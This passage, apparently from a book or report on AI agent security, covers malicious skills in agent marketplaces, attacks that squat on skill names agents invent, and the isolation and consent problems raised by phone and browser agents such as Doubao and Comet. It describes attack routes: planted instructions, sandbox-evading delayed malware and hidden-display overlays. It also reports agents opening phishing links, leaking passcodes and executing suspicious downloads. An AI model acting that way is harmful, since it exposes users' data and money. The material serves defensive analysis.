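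The most widely quoted figure is that 26.1% of skills are vulnerable. It comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, who collected 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after they removed duplicates, very short entries and skills not in English. Their scanner searched for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords, then used a language model to assess the matches in context. On 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's alarms were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. The team considers any rate from 23% to 30% plausible.

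The team deliberately defined vulnerabilities broadly, to include malicious code, careless code and patterns that could be dangerous even when used with good intentions. The scanner could not reliably tell these apart. It also flagged security-testing tools, which need dangerous abilities to do their job. Excluding those tools lowers the figure only slightly, to 24.8%. More seriously, 5.2% of skills had patterns that the team said strongly suggested malicious intent.

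A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues, an overlapping team, tried to confirm which skills were malicious. They collected 98,380 skills from the same two catalogues and used pattern matching to narrow them to 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials and watched what it did. Of the 4,287, 762 behaved suspiciously, for example by contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers independently examined all 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the full collection, and the catalogues removed all 157.

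The 5.2% figure is therefore more than 30 times the confirmed share. Most of the gap probably comes from harmless skills that look suspicious. Of the 605 skills that showed signs of trouble but weren't confirmed as malicious, most were legitimate tools, such as password managers.

Still, 0.16% is a minimum. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer to attack would have passed. The researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed suspects and found that 1.9% were attacks needing several sessions. If that rate holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed suspects, about 80 more skills are malicious and the share rises to roughly 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the test. If many of these skills conceal attacks, the true share is much higher.

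*MalSkills* (2026) independently found a similar rate. It scanned 150,000 skills from seven registries, flagged 620 and confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious, about 0.27% of the total. Koi found 12% on ClawHub, but that was a small marketplace under attack by a few prolific accounts. A user's actual risk depends on which skills they install, so neither percentage measures it. Criminals have little reason to imitate obscure skills, so the danger is probably greatest in popular categories.

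### Skills that do not exist

Many people now ask an agent which skill to install instead of browsing a catalogue. The agent may recommend one that doesn't exist. An attacker who learns which names agents tend to invent can publish a malicious skill under one of them and wait for an agent to recommend it to someone.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, sent 15,000 prompts to four language models and eight agent set-ups. A third of the prompts came from real questions on developer forums, and the rest from descriptions of published skills. The researchers counted a skill name as invented only if they could find it neither in the catalogues nor on GitHub. On average, 36.9% of the names agents recommended were invented. Across all twelve systems, the rate ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%, and together they invented 5,669 different names.

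These percentages count each distinct name once, however often a system recommended it, so a user's chance of receiving an invented name could be higher or lower than 36.9%. Some forum questions have no suitable skill, which explains part of the problem, but systems also invented names when a correct answer was available, at an average rate of 29.4%.

Attackers need the invented skill names to recur, and they do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most common invented name 7.8 times in 10. Each of 410 invented names came from two or more systems, and these names accounted for 15.3% of all recommendations of non-existent skills. Web search helped little, because many names described a real ability or product. Searching for "text-editor-tool", for example, returns many text editors but doesn't show whether anyone has published a skill with that name.

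Of the defences Yuan and colleagues tested, giving the model entries retrieved from a catalogue of real skills worked best. It lowered the rate of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%, but even the best-protected system recommended the right skill only about once in six attempts. Checking whether a name exists would stop working once an attacker had registered it. The researchers therefore want catalogues to reserve commonly invented names, which seems feasible for the 410 shared ones. They measured the opportunity for this attack and did not report thefts that used it.

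### Skills that are safe alone but harmful together

Two skills installed in the same agent can make it possible to steal a document, even if neither skill could do so alone. For example, the agent could read the document with a skill that has no internet access, then send it out with another that can't read files. A marketplace that checks each skill separately won't detect this risk.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such combinations are. Of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, 651 passed an individual check, and these form 211,575 possible pairs. An automatic scanner found a forbidden combination of abilities in 22.25% of the pairs. After people reviewed 200 of the scanner's findings, the team estimated that only 18.2% of all findings were real risks, and that about 4% of pairs are therefore risky.

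The scanner also detected only what a pair of skills could make possible. To test whether agents would use these abilities, the researchers directly asked Claude models to download and run a suspicious program with selected skills installed. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the task in all 39 trials and both downloaded and ran the program in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

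A control experiment weakens the case against the combinations. The researchers kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills, and models complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, with no skills installed. The model's tendency to comply mattered more than the particular pair of skills. This makes sense for an agent with a shell, which can read files and use the internet without any skill. Checking combinations is likely to be more useful for agents with few built-in abilities, because an added skill extends what they can do.

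### How well marketplaces can screen extensions

Suppose a marketplace holds 10,000 extensions, of which 1% are malicious. Its scanner catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will catch 95, miss 5 and raise 198 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be wrong. If only 0.16% of the extensions are malicious, as in the sample from Liu, Chen and colleagues, the same scanner will catch about 15 of 16 and still raise about 200 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms will be wrong.

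Someone has to review those alarms, and Liu, Wang and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill they labelled by hand. At that pace, reviewing the 293 alarms in the first example would take 73 to 147 hours. SkillsMP now lists over 1.7 million skills, so a 2% false-alarm rate there would mean about 34,000 unnecessary reviews.

Real scanners can be far worse than the one in the example. *MalSkillBench* tested several on a collection in which about half the skills were malicious, some of them generated for the test. One scanner found only 8.7% of the malicious skills. Another found 84.0% but wrongly flagged 2,542 clean skills, well over half of the clean skills in the test. At that rate, it would raise more than 6,000 false alarms in the marketplace of 10,000.

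Combining methods works better. Liu, Chen and colleagues used lightweight pattern matching to discard most skills, ran the rest in containers, and saved human review for those that misbehaved. Processing the whole collection took about 72 hours on one server, and two people could review the 762 skills that remained. Attackers can respond by making a skill delay its malicious behavior or check whether it is being tested, but this takes more effort per skill.

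OpenClaw's screening has a similar aim but leaves the decision to software. VirusTotal compares each new skill with known malware, and a language model summarises what the skill does. ClawHub approves skills that the model considers benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks those judged malicious. It also rescans all active skills daily, which may catch harmful updates. OpenClaw concedes that the system may miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

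That weakness matters less while most attackers still use conventional malware, which VirusTotal is good at recognising. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) studied 82 malicious skills disguised as harmless ones and found that 34 (41%) installed other malware. But screening has not kept malicious skills out of marketplaces. *MalSkills* found them in all seven registries it examined, including ClawHub and skills.sh, even though skills.sh used checks from three security companies.

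The five extensions that a scanner misses may also do disproportionate harm. As with prompt injection, attackers can keep trying different versions of a malicious skill until one passes the scanner. They can then promote that version, so the missed extensions may be among the most popular.

Marketplaces can check publishers as well as files. Two accounts uploaded 90% of the malicious packages that Antiy CERT found on ClawHub, so a limit on uploads from new accounts would probably have slowed the campaign and given reviewers time to notice it. Criminals could spread their uploads over more accounts, though this would take more effort, and the limit would make honest newcomers wait longer to publish.

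## Why isolation between applications fails when an agent works across them

A malicious skill or a planted email can only make an agent do what its access already allows, so the damage depends on how many applications the agent can reach. Operating systems and browsers normally contain such damage through application isolation, which prevents one program from reading another's data or controlling it without permission. An agent that works across applications has that permission for many of them at once, and what it reads in one can affect what it does in the others.

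### What isolation guarantees

Phones have the strictest form of isolation. Android gives each app a private folder and runs it under a separate user account, a mechanism Linux originally used to separate people sharing a computer. If a torch app tries to open the banking app's files, the operating system blocks it. Apps need permission to use shared resources such as the camera or the contact list. iPhones work on the same principle. Isolation also limits what an attacker can do after taking over a legitimate app, because the attacker gets only the access that the app had, unless the operating system also has a flaw.

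Desktop systems mostly separate users rather than programs, so two programs started by the same person can usually read the same documents, and often each other's settings and stored keys. This is how the coding agent at PocketOS could find a token in a file unrelated to its task. Newer versions of macOS ask the user before a program records the screen or opens certain folders, but a program started from the terminal generally gets whatever access the terminal has.

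Browsers isolate websites through the same-origin policy. An origin is a protocol, host name and port together, such as https, mail.example and 443. Code on a page from one origin can't read pages from another. Without this rule, any news site could read a visitor's email in the background, because the browser attaches the visitor's login cookies when it contacts the mail site. The news page can still make the browser send some requests to the mail site, but it can't read the replies unless the mail site allows it.

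### Permitted exceptions

A phone whose apps could exchange nothing would be almost useless, so every system allows exceptions to isolation. Most are narrow. The share button passes one photo from the gallery to a messaging app, and the clipboard holds whatever the user last copied. In both cases the user chooses what to transfer and when.

Screen capture is much broader, since one picture can contain anything that an app displays. Up to Android 9, apps that the phone maker had given special privileges could capture the screen silently. Android 10 limited silent capture to apps with signature permissions, according to the Android Open Source Project's *受限的屏幕读取*, a page of documentation for phone makers. Android grants these permissions only to software signed with the same cryptographic key as the operating system, which in practice the phone maker controls. Any other app has to show the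 user a dialog each time it starts capturing, and the user can't turn the dialog off.

An app can also mark a window as secure with a setting called FLAG_SECURE, which makes screenshots of the window come out blank. Android Developers, Google's documentation site, recommends the setting for sensitive information but cautions that it does not reliably defend against overlays, which are windows that one app draws on top of another. The setting also protects only the windows to which developers apply it.

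Accessibility services are the broadest exception to isolation open to ordinary apps, because they let an app both read what other apps display and act in them. MITRE ATT&CK therefore advises warning users against granting this access, and notes that a company can limit it to approved apps on the phones it manages. The user normally has to switch on each service, but a phone maker can switch on the one for its own assistant.

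In March 2025, a reporter for the Chinese newspaper 海峡都市报 (2025) tried several phone assistants and found that some asked for authorisation, others had accessibility permissions on by default, and a few offered no way to turn them off. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a think tank affiliated with a Chinese media group, examined six phones with AI agents and interviewed manufacturers, engineers and legal scholars. According to *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026), it found that the agents used accessibility permissions to read everything on the screen and to click, press and swipe without notifying the user. They could see bank card passwords and chat logs. Some phones turned the permissions off after the task, while others turned them on to order a car through the ride-hailing app Didi and then left them on.

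Sacks gives no breakdown by phone, so we can't tell from the study how common each practice was, even among the six. An agent that can see a password also doesn't necessarily record it or send it anywhere. But whatever the agent does with the access, leaving it on is an easily fixed fault that keeps the whole screen open to the assistant after the ride that justified it has ended.

### Hardy's compiler

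The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a system folder called SYSX. A user could run the compiler and name a file for its optional debugging output.

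The compiler also collected statistics on its own use and had to store them in SYSX. Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy*, a summary of the paper, explains that Tymshare had therefore given the compiler permission to write to any file in that folder. The folder also held the company's billing file. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

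The isolation worked as its designers intended. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the file, and it did. But the system could not check on whose behalf the compiler was writing. The compiler had one authority from Tymshare and another from the user, and when it opened a file, nothing recorded which one it was using.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. If users had to supply a capability for the output file instead of its name, someone with no right to the billing file could not choose it for output.

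An AI agent is in a similar position to the compiler, but the remedy helps it less. Outsiders could influence the compiler only through a file name, whereas any text on the screen can influence an agent. The agent may also already hold valid capabilities for the user's mail and bank account, so a stranger's message only has to affect how the agent uses them. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined when a program is free from such attacks and related this to information-flow integrity, roughly the property that untrusted input can't influence trusted results. Integrity is the more useful idea for agents, because checking whether an agent may make payments can't reveal whether a stranger's words influenced a payment.

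### The argument step by step

The case that isolation fails when an agent works across applications has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Isolation stops a program only from reaching what it has no access to.
2. A task that spans several apps needs an agent that can read and act in those apps.
3. The agent puts what it reads from all of them into one working memory.
4. It can't reliably tell data in that memory from orders.
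5. Therefore, content in one app can steer the agent's actions in another.

Almost by definition, isolation between applications doesn't stop an agent that has been given access across them. Android, for example, doesn't stop an accessibility service that the user has switched on. FLAG_SECURE is a partial exception because it blanks screenshots even when the app taking them has permission to capture the screen. It can keep an agent from reading a payment page, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading one unprotected app and acting in another.

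An agent working across apps needs some access to them, but usually far less than GUI agents have. To book a train around the user's meetings, it has to read those meetings in the calendar and act in the ticket app, but it doesn't need the banking app, the photos or even the rest of the calendar. Apple's App Intents and Google's AppFunctions can provide such narrow access. *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, points out that Apple's assistant can't use functions that the developer hasn't declared.

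A GUI agent has trouble limiting itself to the information its task requires. Android can grant or refuse access to the screen, but it has no permission that covers only part of it, such as the departure times in a timetable. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this a "privilege paradox" in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, a security study from Tsinghua University. If a private message arrives while the agent is booking a ticket, the notification can appear in the same screenshot as the timetable.

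A model's working memory is the single sequence described earlier, which mixes the user's request with whatever the agent has read. Zou and colleagues contrast this with operating systems, which keep the memory of different programs apart. Designers could separate an agent's memory too. For example, one model could read a stranger's email and pass only a date, in a fixed format, to a second model that can act. An instruction planted in the email could then falsify the date but couldn't order a payment. This works for appointments but not for replying to a complaint, where the agent has to use what the customer wrote.

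Long-term memory lets information from one application affect another much later. If an agent stores a false statement from a web page about which bank the user prefers, the statement may affect a payment weeks later, when nobody remembers the page. Sacks reports that ByteDance's phone assistant, Doubao, has such a memory, which is off by default and stores preferences on the phone.

Models can tell data from instructions to some degree, but not reliably. In the prompt injection tests described earlier, attack success rates ranged from a fraction of a percent to more than half, depending on the model, the attacker and the safeguards.

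The conclusion follows from the premises, but it only establishes what can happen. It also omits some of the danger, because an agent can copy a password from a private note into a public message without anyone having planted an instruction. A model that recognised every planted instruction could still make this mistake, and the user would lose the same protection.

### Twenty apps and one agent

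Suppose a phone has 20 apps, each fully isolated from the rest. Without isolation, each app could influence the 19 others, so isolation blocks 20 × 19 = 380 paths from one app to another. Both directions count because mail influencing the bank is a different danger from the bank influencing mail. A single agent with access to all 20 apps can connect them along all 380 paths.

The figure of 380 is an upper limit. Real apps already have some permitted links, and most of the pairs are harmless, since few attackers would try to reach a calculator through a weather app. A pair is dangerous mainly if outsiders can put text in one app and the other can send something out, spend money or delete data. Suppose that six of the 20 apps show text from outsiders and five can do at least one of those things, with mail and messaging in both groups. That makes 6 × 5 − 2 = 28 dangerous pairs, after subtracting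 the two cases in which an app would be paired with itself.

An agent with access to *n* apps connects *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, counting each direction separately, so the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of apps. An agent with 20 apps connects 380 pairs, one with ten connects 90, and one with three connects six. Restricting an agent to the apps that a task requires therefore removes a larger share of the connections than of the apps.

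### People carry data between apps too

People have always carried information between isolated apps. A user who reads an address in an email and types it into a map does what the two apps could not do on their own. Fraud works the same way when a message frightens someone into opening their banking app and sending money. On this view, isolation never covered what passes through the user, and an agent only carries information faster.

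Isolation restricts programs and leaves the user to decide what moves between applications. When an agent works across applications, that decision passes to a program that strangers can send text to. Whether this makes things worse depends partly on whether the agent is easier to fool than the user. Some people would probably be safer with a good agent reading their mail, because they click on links without checking them.

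An agent that works across applications adds two risks, even if it is as intelligent as its user. It carries more information between applications, because its screenshot captures everything on the page, while a person copying an address from an email takes only the address. Fraudsters who target people also have to find those who will believe a particular story, but millions of phones may run the same model, so a text that fools it once may work on many of them.

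### How Doubao reads the screen and taps

ByteDance's Doubao assistant is the clearest example of an agent with system-level access to other apps. Its first version ran on the Nubia M153, and ByteDance released a consumer version on 14 September 2026. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reports that the consumer version offers phone operation as a beta feature, which carries out tasks across apps through simulated taps and supported tools. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) reports that, at a conference in Shanghai in July, Honor, StepFun and Nubia also showed phones with agents that work across several apps.

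Zou and colleagues found that AutoAction, the assistant's component that operates apps, has permission to read the screen's image buffer, capture protected video output, inject events, and list, reorder and close running tasks. It can open an app on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software, and work there while the user does something else on the physical screen. Zou and colleagues call these permissions "God Mode" and write that they bypass the app sandbox.

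ByteDance disputes part of this. After videos claimed that the assistant could capture protected content such as a bank's on-screen keyboard, the company published a technical explanation on 13 December 2025 calling the claim a misunderstanding. It said the assistant uses Android's ordinary screenshot function and respects the secure setting that apps declare. GMT8 Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025) reports the explanation in English.

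The Tsinghua tests support ByteDance on this point, since the assistant's screenshots failed on pages that apps had marked as secure. Both descriptions can be true, because the software holds a permission that its developer has chosen not to use. That choice may be what matters to a user who trusts ByteDance, but an attacker who took control of the component might not be bound by it. The principle of least privilege suggests removing a capture permission the product doesn't use.

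Sacks, citing an industry expert in a Chinese newspaper, reports that the assistant also uploads screenshots from each step of a task to the cloud, where ByteDance's model processes them without storing them or training on them. Positive Technologies' *AI‑powered smartphone* (2026) reports that DARKNAVY, a security research group, found that some developers don't block screenshots of sensitive pages, so private data can end up in the uploaded images. A viral video, since removed, showed a user's bank balance on other devices where the user was logged in to Doubao. The video doesn't show how the balance got there, but it illustrates why protecting the phone's own files isn't enough once an agent has copied what was on the screen.

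When a finger touches the screen, the hardware reports it to Android's input service, which sends the foreground app an event containing the position, time and kind of touch. A program with the INJECT_EVENTS permission can send the input service its own event, which reaches the app in the same way. The app's only evidence of a touch is the event it receives from the operating system, and the operating system now reports the agent's taps as touches too.

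Zou and colleagues add that Android has no standard way for an agent to prove its identity to an app. An app with defences against malware that taps the screen on its own must therefore either block the agent too or weaken those defences. The problem is acute for banks. Sacks reports that they could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, so a transfer the agent made by mistake would look like one the customer had ordered.

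This applies to single taps, but an app can still look for other signs, such as unusual timing or a phone model known to include an agent. Positive Technologies cites media reports that some apps responded to Doubao by making users solve puzzles to prove they were human or by logging them out. Such signs can mislead. In September 2026, owners of Nubia's newer NaviX Ultra reported that the game Honor of Kings had warned them about their device and logged them out. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reports that Doubao denied operating the game and that nobody has confirmed the cause. If the game was reacting to the phone itself, it excluded people who had not used the agent in the game.

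*豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a protocol in the consumer version of the Doubao phone assistant that lets developers forbid all automated operation or only screenshots, simulated input or changes to content. By mid-October, 151 apps had refused operation. The protocol's settings are more precise than the underlying Android permission, INJECT_EVENTS, but according to 虎嗅网, the assistant still uses that permission and apps have no technical means of resisting it. If so, the protocol works because Doubao follows it, since Android would still deliver a forbidden tap.

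### The Tsinghua tests

Zou and colleagues tested Doubao without access to its code and published the results in February 2026. They chose it because it was capable and closely integrated with the phone, and they stress that they don't consider it uniquely insecure. They report a series of case studies, for which they don't give the number of trials, and a benchmark with exact counts.

In one case study, the researchers installed counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail and asked the assistant to open the apps, and it opened the counterfeits. The assistant recognised apps by their icons, visible text and package names (the identifiers Android uses for installed apps) and didn't check the cryptographic signature that identifies the developer. A person might have made the same mistake, and a counterfeit must first be installed on the phone. Once it is, Android's isolation doesn't help, because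 it protects the counterfeit like any other app while the agent types the user's information into it.

The assistant also misread buttons and links on a web page, in an email and in a note. Relying on screenshots makes such errors more likely because the screen can change between the screenshot and the tap. DARKNAVY warned that an attacker could exploit this gap by replacing a button just before the agent presses it. Even without an attacker, the assistant in the Tsinghua tests got stuck in a loop when asked to connect a Bluetooth device, because it kept waiting for the list of devices to stop refreshing.

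The phishing test shows most clearly how an agent defeats isolation. The user asked the assistant to check a recent email, which contained a link labelled as a way to open a spreadsheet. The assistant tapped the link without checking the address. It did not open properly in the mail app, so the assistant copied the address, pasted it into the browser and opened the site without warning the user that it might be malicious.

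The mail app and the browser were isolated from each other, and neither broke the rules. The failed link would have stopped many attacks, or at least made a person pause, but the assistant treated it as an obstacle to the task. This persistence is useful when a link is merely broken, and an agent that gave up at every failure would complete few tasks. The assistant's mistake was treating an unknown address like any other technical problem.

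Another test involved a malicious app that the user had already allowed to use accessibility services and draw over other apps. The app waited until the assistant opened Gmail on the virtual display, which the user could not see, and then showed a false network error on that display only, with a button to refresh the page. The assistant pressed the button, and the app could turn that tap into a different action. An app with those two permissions could do a lot of harm without an agent, so this test is weaker evidence against Doubao than the phishing link. But it shows that a hidden display removes the user's chance to notice something odd.

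The assistant also leaked data when there was no attacker. When the user asked it to forward a recent message, it sent a verification code to another contact. In a separate test, a user asked it to forward a note about a seminar. The note contained a passcode and an explicit instruction not to include the passcode in the message, but the assistant included it anyway. The assistant should have followed that instruction, so a simple rule such as "ignore all instructions in content" is a poor solution.

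The researchers gave two versions of Doubao 80 tasks selected from MobileSafetyBench, an existing test for phone agents. The Pro version uses more intensive reasoning in the cloud.

| Outcome | Tasks | Standard | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an ordinary task | 35 | 26 | 27 |
| Failed a safety task | 45 | 19 | 18 |
| Followed a planted instruction | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mishandled private information | 13 | 7 | 5 |

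The last two rows are part of the 45 safety tasks. The standard version failed 42.2% of the 45 and Pro failed 40.0%, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of over 50%. Zou and colleagues call these "attack success" rates, which is misleading, because 35 of the tasks tested judgement about topics such as bias, offensive content, ethics and private information. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a stranger could hijack the assistant.

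On the ten tasks that contained planted instructions, both versions of the assistant resisted every time. This counts against the strong claim that any text in one app can control an agent in another. But ten tasks are few. If such attacks succeeded 25% of the time, the assistant would still resist all ten about 6% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had defences against known attack patterns, and they point to a harder test in which it completed a memo containing instructions for making an illegal chemical. But the user had asked it to fill in the gaps, so this was a failure to refuse harmful content and doesn't show that a planted instruction would have worked.

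The assistant also refused some dangerous actions, including deleting email and transferring money, and ByteDance had blocked it from operating many banking and messaging apps. These limits reduce both the number of connected pairs counted earlier and the number of tasks the assistant can do. Zou and colleagues see the remaining failures as a reason to replace screen-reading altogether, and propose a redesigned system. Their evidence that screen-reading is the main problem is weaker than their evidence that the failures occur. Pro did only slightly better than the standard version, but one comparison between two products can't rule out that a better model would have avoided most of the mistakes.

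### Agents in the browser

An AI browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, click and fill in forms for the user. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, both launched in 2025, are examples. If the agent works in the user's normal browser profile, it can access every site where the user is logged in, much as Doubao can access apps on a phone.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts on web pages, so it doesn't apply to the agent. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a discussion forum while a webmail account is open in another tab. A script on the forum can't read the mail. But if the agent follows an instruction in a forum comment to look up a code in the mailbox and post it as a reply, it can open the mail site using the user's cookies, read the code and post it on the forum. Each site receives only requests that the user could have made. The browser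 has no forbidden access to block, because the agent carries the code between the sites in its working memory.

Web developers have dealt with a simpler confused deputy problem, cross-site request forgery. A malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as one to change an email address, and the browser attaches the user's cookies. Sites defend against this by putting a secret value in their forms and rejecting requests that lack it. The malicious page can't read the form, so it can't copy the value.

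This defence doesn't work against a misled agent. The agent opens the real form and presses the real button, so the request includes the secret value. Like a bank that receives a tap from Doubao, the site can at most ask for a confirmation that the agent can't give, such as a fingerprint.

An agent that works in a separate profile with no logins avoids most of this danger. It can compare prices or read the news, but a planted instruction cannot make it open the user's mailbox. The user has to log it in for anything that requires an account, but it can then reach only those accounts. This reduces the number of connected pairs, as limiting an agent to a few apps does.

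In a logged-in browser, the attack's success rate would depend mainly on the model and the checks around it, as in the browser test of Claude Fable 5.1 described earlier.

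## Whether the user's consent is enough to let an agent operate an app

When a phone agent taps "pay" in a shopping app, the user has usually agreed to it in some form, but the company that runs the app may not have. If the user's consent is enough, the company cannot block the agent. If the company must also agree, a rule known as double consent, it can block agents that its customers want to use, including those of its competitors. The question has been debated publicly in China since December 2025, and American courts have begun to address it too.

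### From the first blocks to a list of 151 apps

The Chinese dispute began with ByteDance's phone assistant, Doubao. Within days of its launch on the Nubia M153, users who had it operate WeChat reported that the app closed unexpectedly. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) describes warnings and logouts from WeChat and prompts from the shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay. Sacks writes that these companies blocked the phone. According to Yicai Global, a WeChat representative denied that the company had taken any specific action and suggested that the assistant may have triggered existing security controls. Both accounts may be accurate, because a control designed to stop malware that taps the screen would also stop Doubao. ByteDance then restricted what the assistant could do in finance, reward schemes and games.

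ByteDance introduced its proposed settlement, the opt-out protocol described earlier, alongside the consumer version on 14 September 2026. The Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) also lets developers apply its settings to single pages of an app. 凤凰网科技 reports that for the first 30 days Doubao operated only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's own apps and those whose developers had expressly agreed. After 14 October it began to expand to every app whose developer had not refused. Developers can still refuse later, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days.

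During the 30 days, the protocol did not cover developers who had said nothing. After the change on 14 October, it covered them by default, even if they had never heard of it. This matters because there are millions of phone apps, and few of their developers can have been following ByteDance's announcements.

Of the 151 apps that had refused by then, 65 belong to Tencent, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to Kuaishou and 11 to Meituan, counting affiliates, so four groups account for three-quarters of the list. The rest include apps from two large banks and the three national telecom operators, as well as the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi. The refusals cover only operation by the assistant, and people can still install these apps on the phone and use them by hand (吕, 2026, *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*).

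### The case for the user's permission

People have always been free to choose how they use an app. They can hand the phone to a friend, have a secretary answer their messages, or use a screen reader that reads every app aloud, all without asking Tencent. A web browser fetches pages for its user without a contract with each website. On this view, an agent is another such tool. The account, the messages and the money belong to the user, who has told the agent to act. As Sacks summarises the reasoning, the device's owner has already given the agent its task and the data, so perhaps nobody else's permission is necessary.

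In practice, if every app's owner also had to agree, a new assistant would depend on the companies with the most to lose from it. WeChat is close to indispensable in China, and an assistant that can't read messages there can't book a table based on a chat about dinner plans. *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说"不"？* (2026), a report by 央视新闻, the state broadcaster's news service, concedes that negotiating access one company at a time is slow. Such agreements do, however, make it much clearer who is responsible for what.

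The comparison with a friend or a screen reader is weaker than it looks, though. A screen reader doesn't decide what to press. A friend does, but handles only one phone, while a trick that fools an agent may work on every phone that runs it. The comparison does show that an app's owner has no general right to approve whoever or whatever helps a customer, so an owner who wants to refuse agents needs a reason specific to agents.

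### What banks lose when they cannot recognise the customer

Banks have such a reason, because their defences against malware that taps through a victim's banking app also react to an honest agent.

Suppose a bank sees a million sessions a day, and 500 of them contain artificial taps: 100 from malware and 400 from harmless sources such as accessibility tools. If the bank interrupts all 500, one interruption in five stops a fraud. Now suppose that agents operate the app in 2% of sessions. About 20,500 sessions then contain artificial taps, but only 100 of them, roughly one in 200, are frauds. The bank can keep interrupting them all, which makes the agent useless and angers honest customers, or it can stop treating artificial taps as a warning and let more thefts through. These numbers are invented, but any popular agent that a bank can't tell apart from malware will have this effect.

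Some of the harm then falls on people who never used an agent, because the weakened control had protected them too. This is a good argument against the claim that the matter concerns only users and their own phones. Similarly, a player who lets software play a game gains an advantage over the others, which is one reason Tencent's rules forbid unauthorised third-party software.

App companies also worry about who pays when an agent acting with the user's permission sends money to the wrong place. 央视新闻 reports that this unsettled question of responsibility is their first concern.

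The fraud argument justifies giving a bank the right to know when it is dealing with an agent and to set conditions for risky actions, but it does not justify a ban. If agents identified themselves reliably, the bank could restore most of the lost signal by separating known agents from unexplained taps. It could also let an agent read a balance but require the customer to make transfers.

### Traffic and advertising

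Critics suspect that the platforms are motivated more by money than by security. An app earns money when people open it, look around and see advertisements. An agent that orders the cheapest noodles skips the browsing and the advertisements, and whoever makes the agent decides which shop gets the order. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told a forum in Beijing days after the launch that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake", in Sacks's translation.

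The list of refusals gives this suspicion some support, since DeepSeek and Kimi are neither banks nor mainly private messaging apps. 吕 attributes refusals of this kind to competition and control, because another company's assistant could use an app's screens to do its own work. Alipay has built its own portal through which agents can order food and use financial services. This suggests that it accepts agents where it sets the terms, which is consistent with either motive.

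The protocol's page-by-page settings offer a rough test of why a shop refuses the assistant. A shop concerned only about payments could refuse it on the payment page and still let it search for shoes. A shop that refuses it everywhere has either broader concerns or a commercial motive. The test can't settle individual cases, because the published list doesn't include reasons, and a cautious legal department might well refuse everything until somebody has decided who bears the losses.

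ByteDance has a commercial interest too. Its own apps were open to the assistant from the first day, and the assistant could send customers to the large shopping business on Douyin, ByteDance's video app. Some Chinese commentators therefore want regulators to treat agents as gatekeepers under competition law, for example by forbidding Doubao to steer users to Douyin's shops.

A company can have both a selfish reason and a sound one for refusing to let an agent operate its app, so guessing at its motive helps little. Tencent gains if people keep opening WeChat, but WeChat's users also gain if malware can't pass as an assistant. A regulator has to ask whether the security reason would justify the refusal by itself. It probably would for a bank transfer and probably wouldn't for a search of a shop's catalogue.

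### People who agreed to nothing

Both sides of the dispute tend to overlook the other people whose messages appear on the screen. When a user asks an agent to find the time of a dinner in a group chat of 50, the screenshots may contain messages from the 49 other members, who didn't choose the agent and may not know it exists. Doubao uploads such screenshots to ByteDance's servers for processing.

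Anyone who sends a message takes the risk that the recipient will show it to somebody else. The recipient has never needed the sender's consent to do this, and requiring it would make most agents unlawful in any chat. But an agent may send the whole conversation to a company every time the user looks up an address, while a friend who glances at a message rarely passes the conversation to a company at all.

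The owner's refusal happens to protect these people, since an assistant that stays out of WeChat can't take screenshots of its chats. But Tencent refuses for its own reasons, and if it signed a profitable deal with ByteDance, the 49 would still have no say. Double consent therefore doesn't solve their problem. A more direct solution, which Sacks lists among the early proposals, is to process chat logs and photo albums on the phone and never upload them. However, a phone can run only a smaller and usually less capable model.

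### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon raised the same question in a federal court in California in November 2025. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon complained that the agent did this without Amazon's permission and presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser so that Amazon couldn't recognise it. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user has the same rights as the user, and that Amazon mainly wanted people to keep seeing advertisements.

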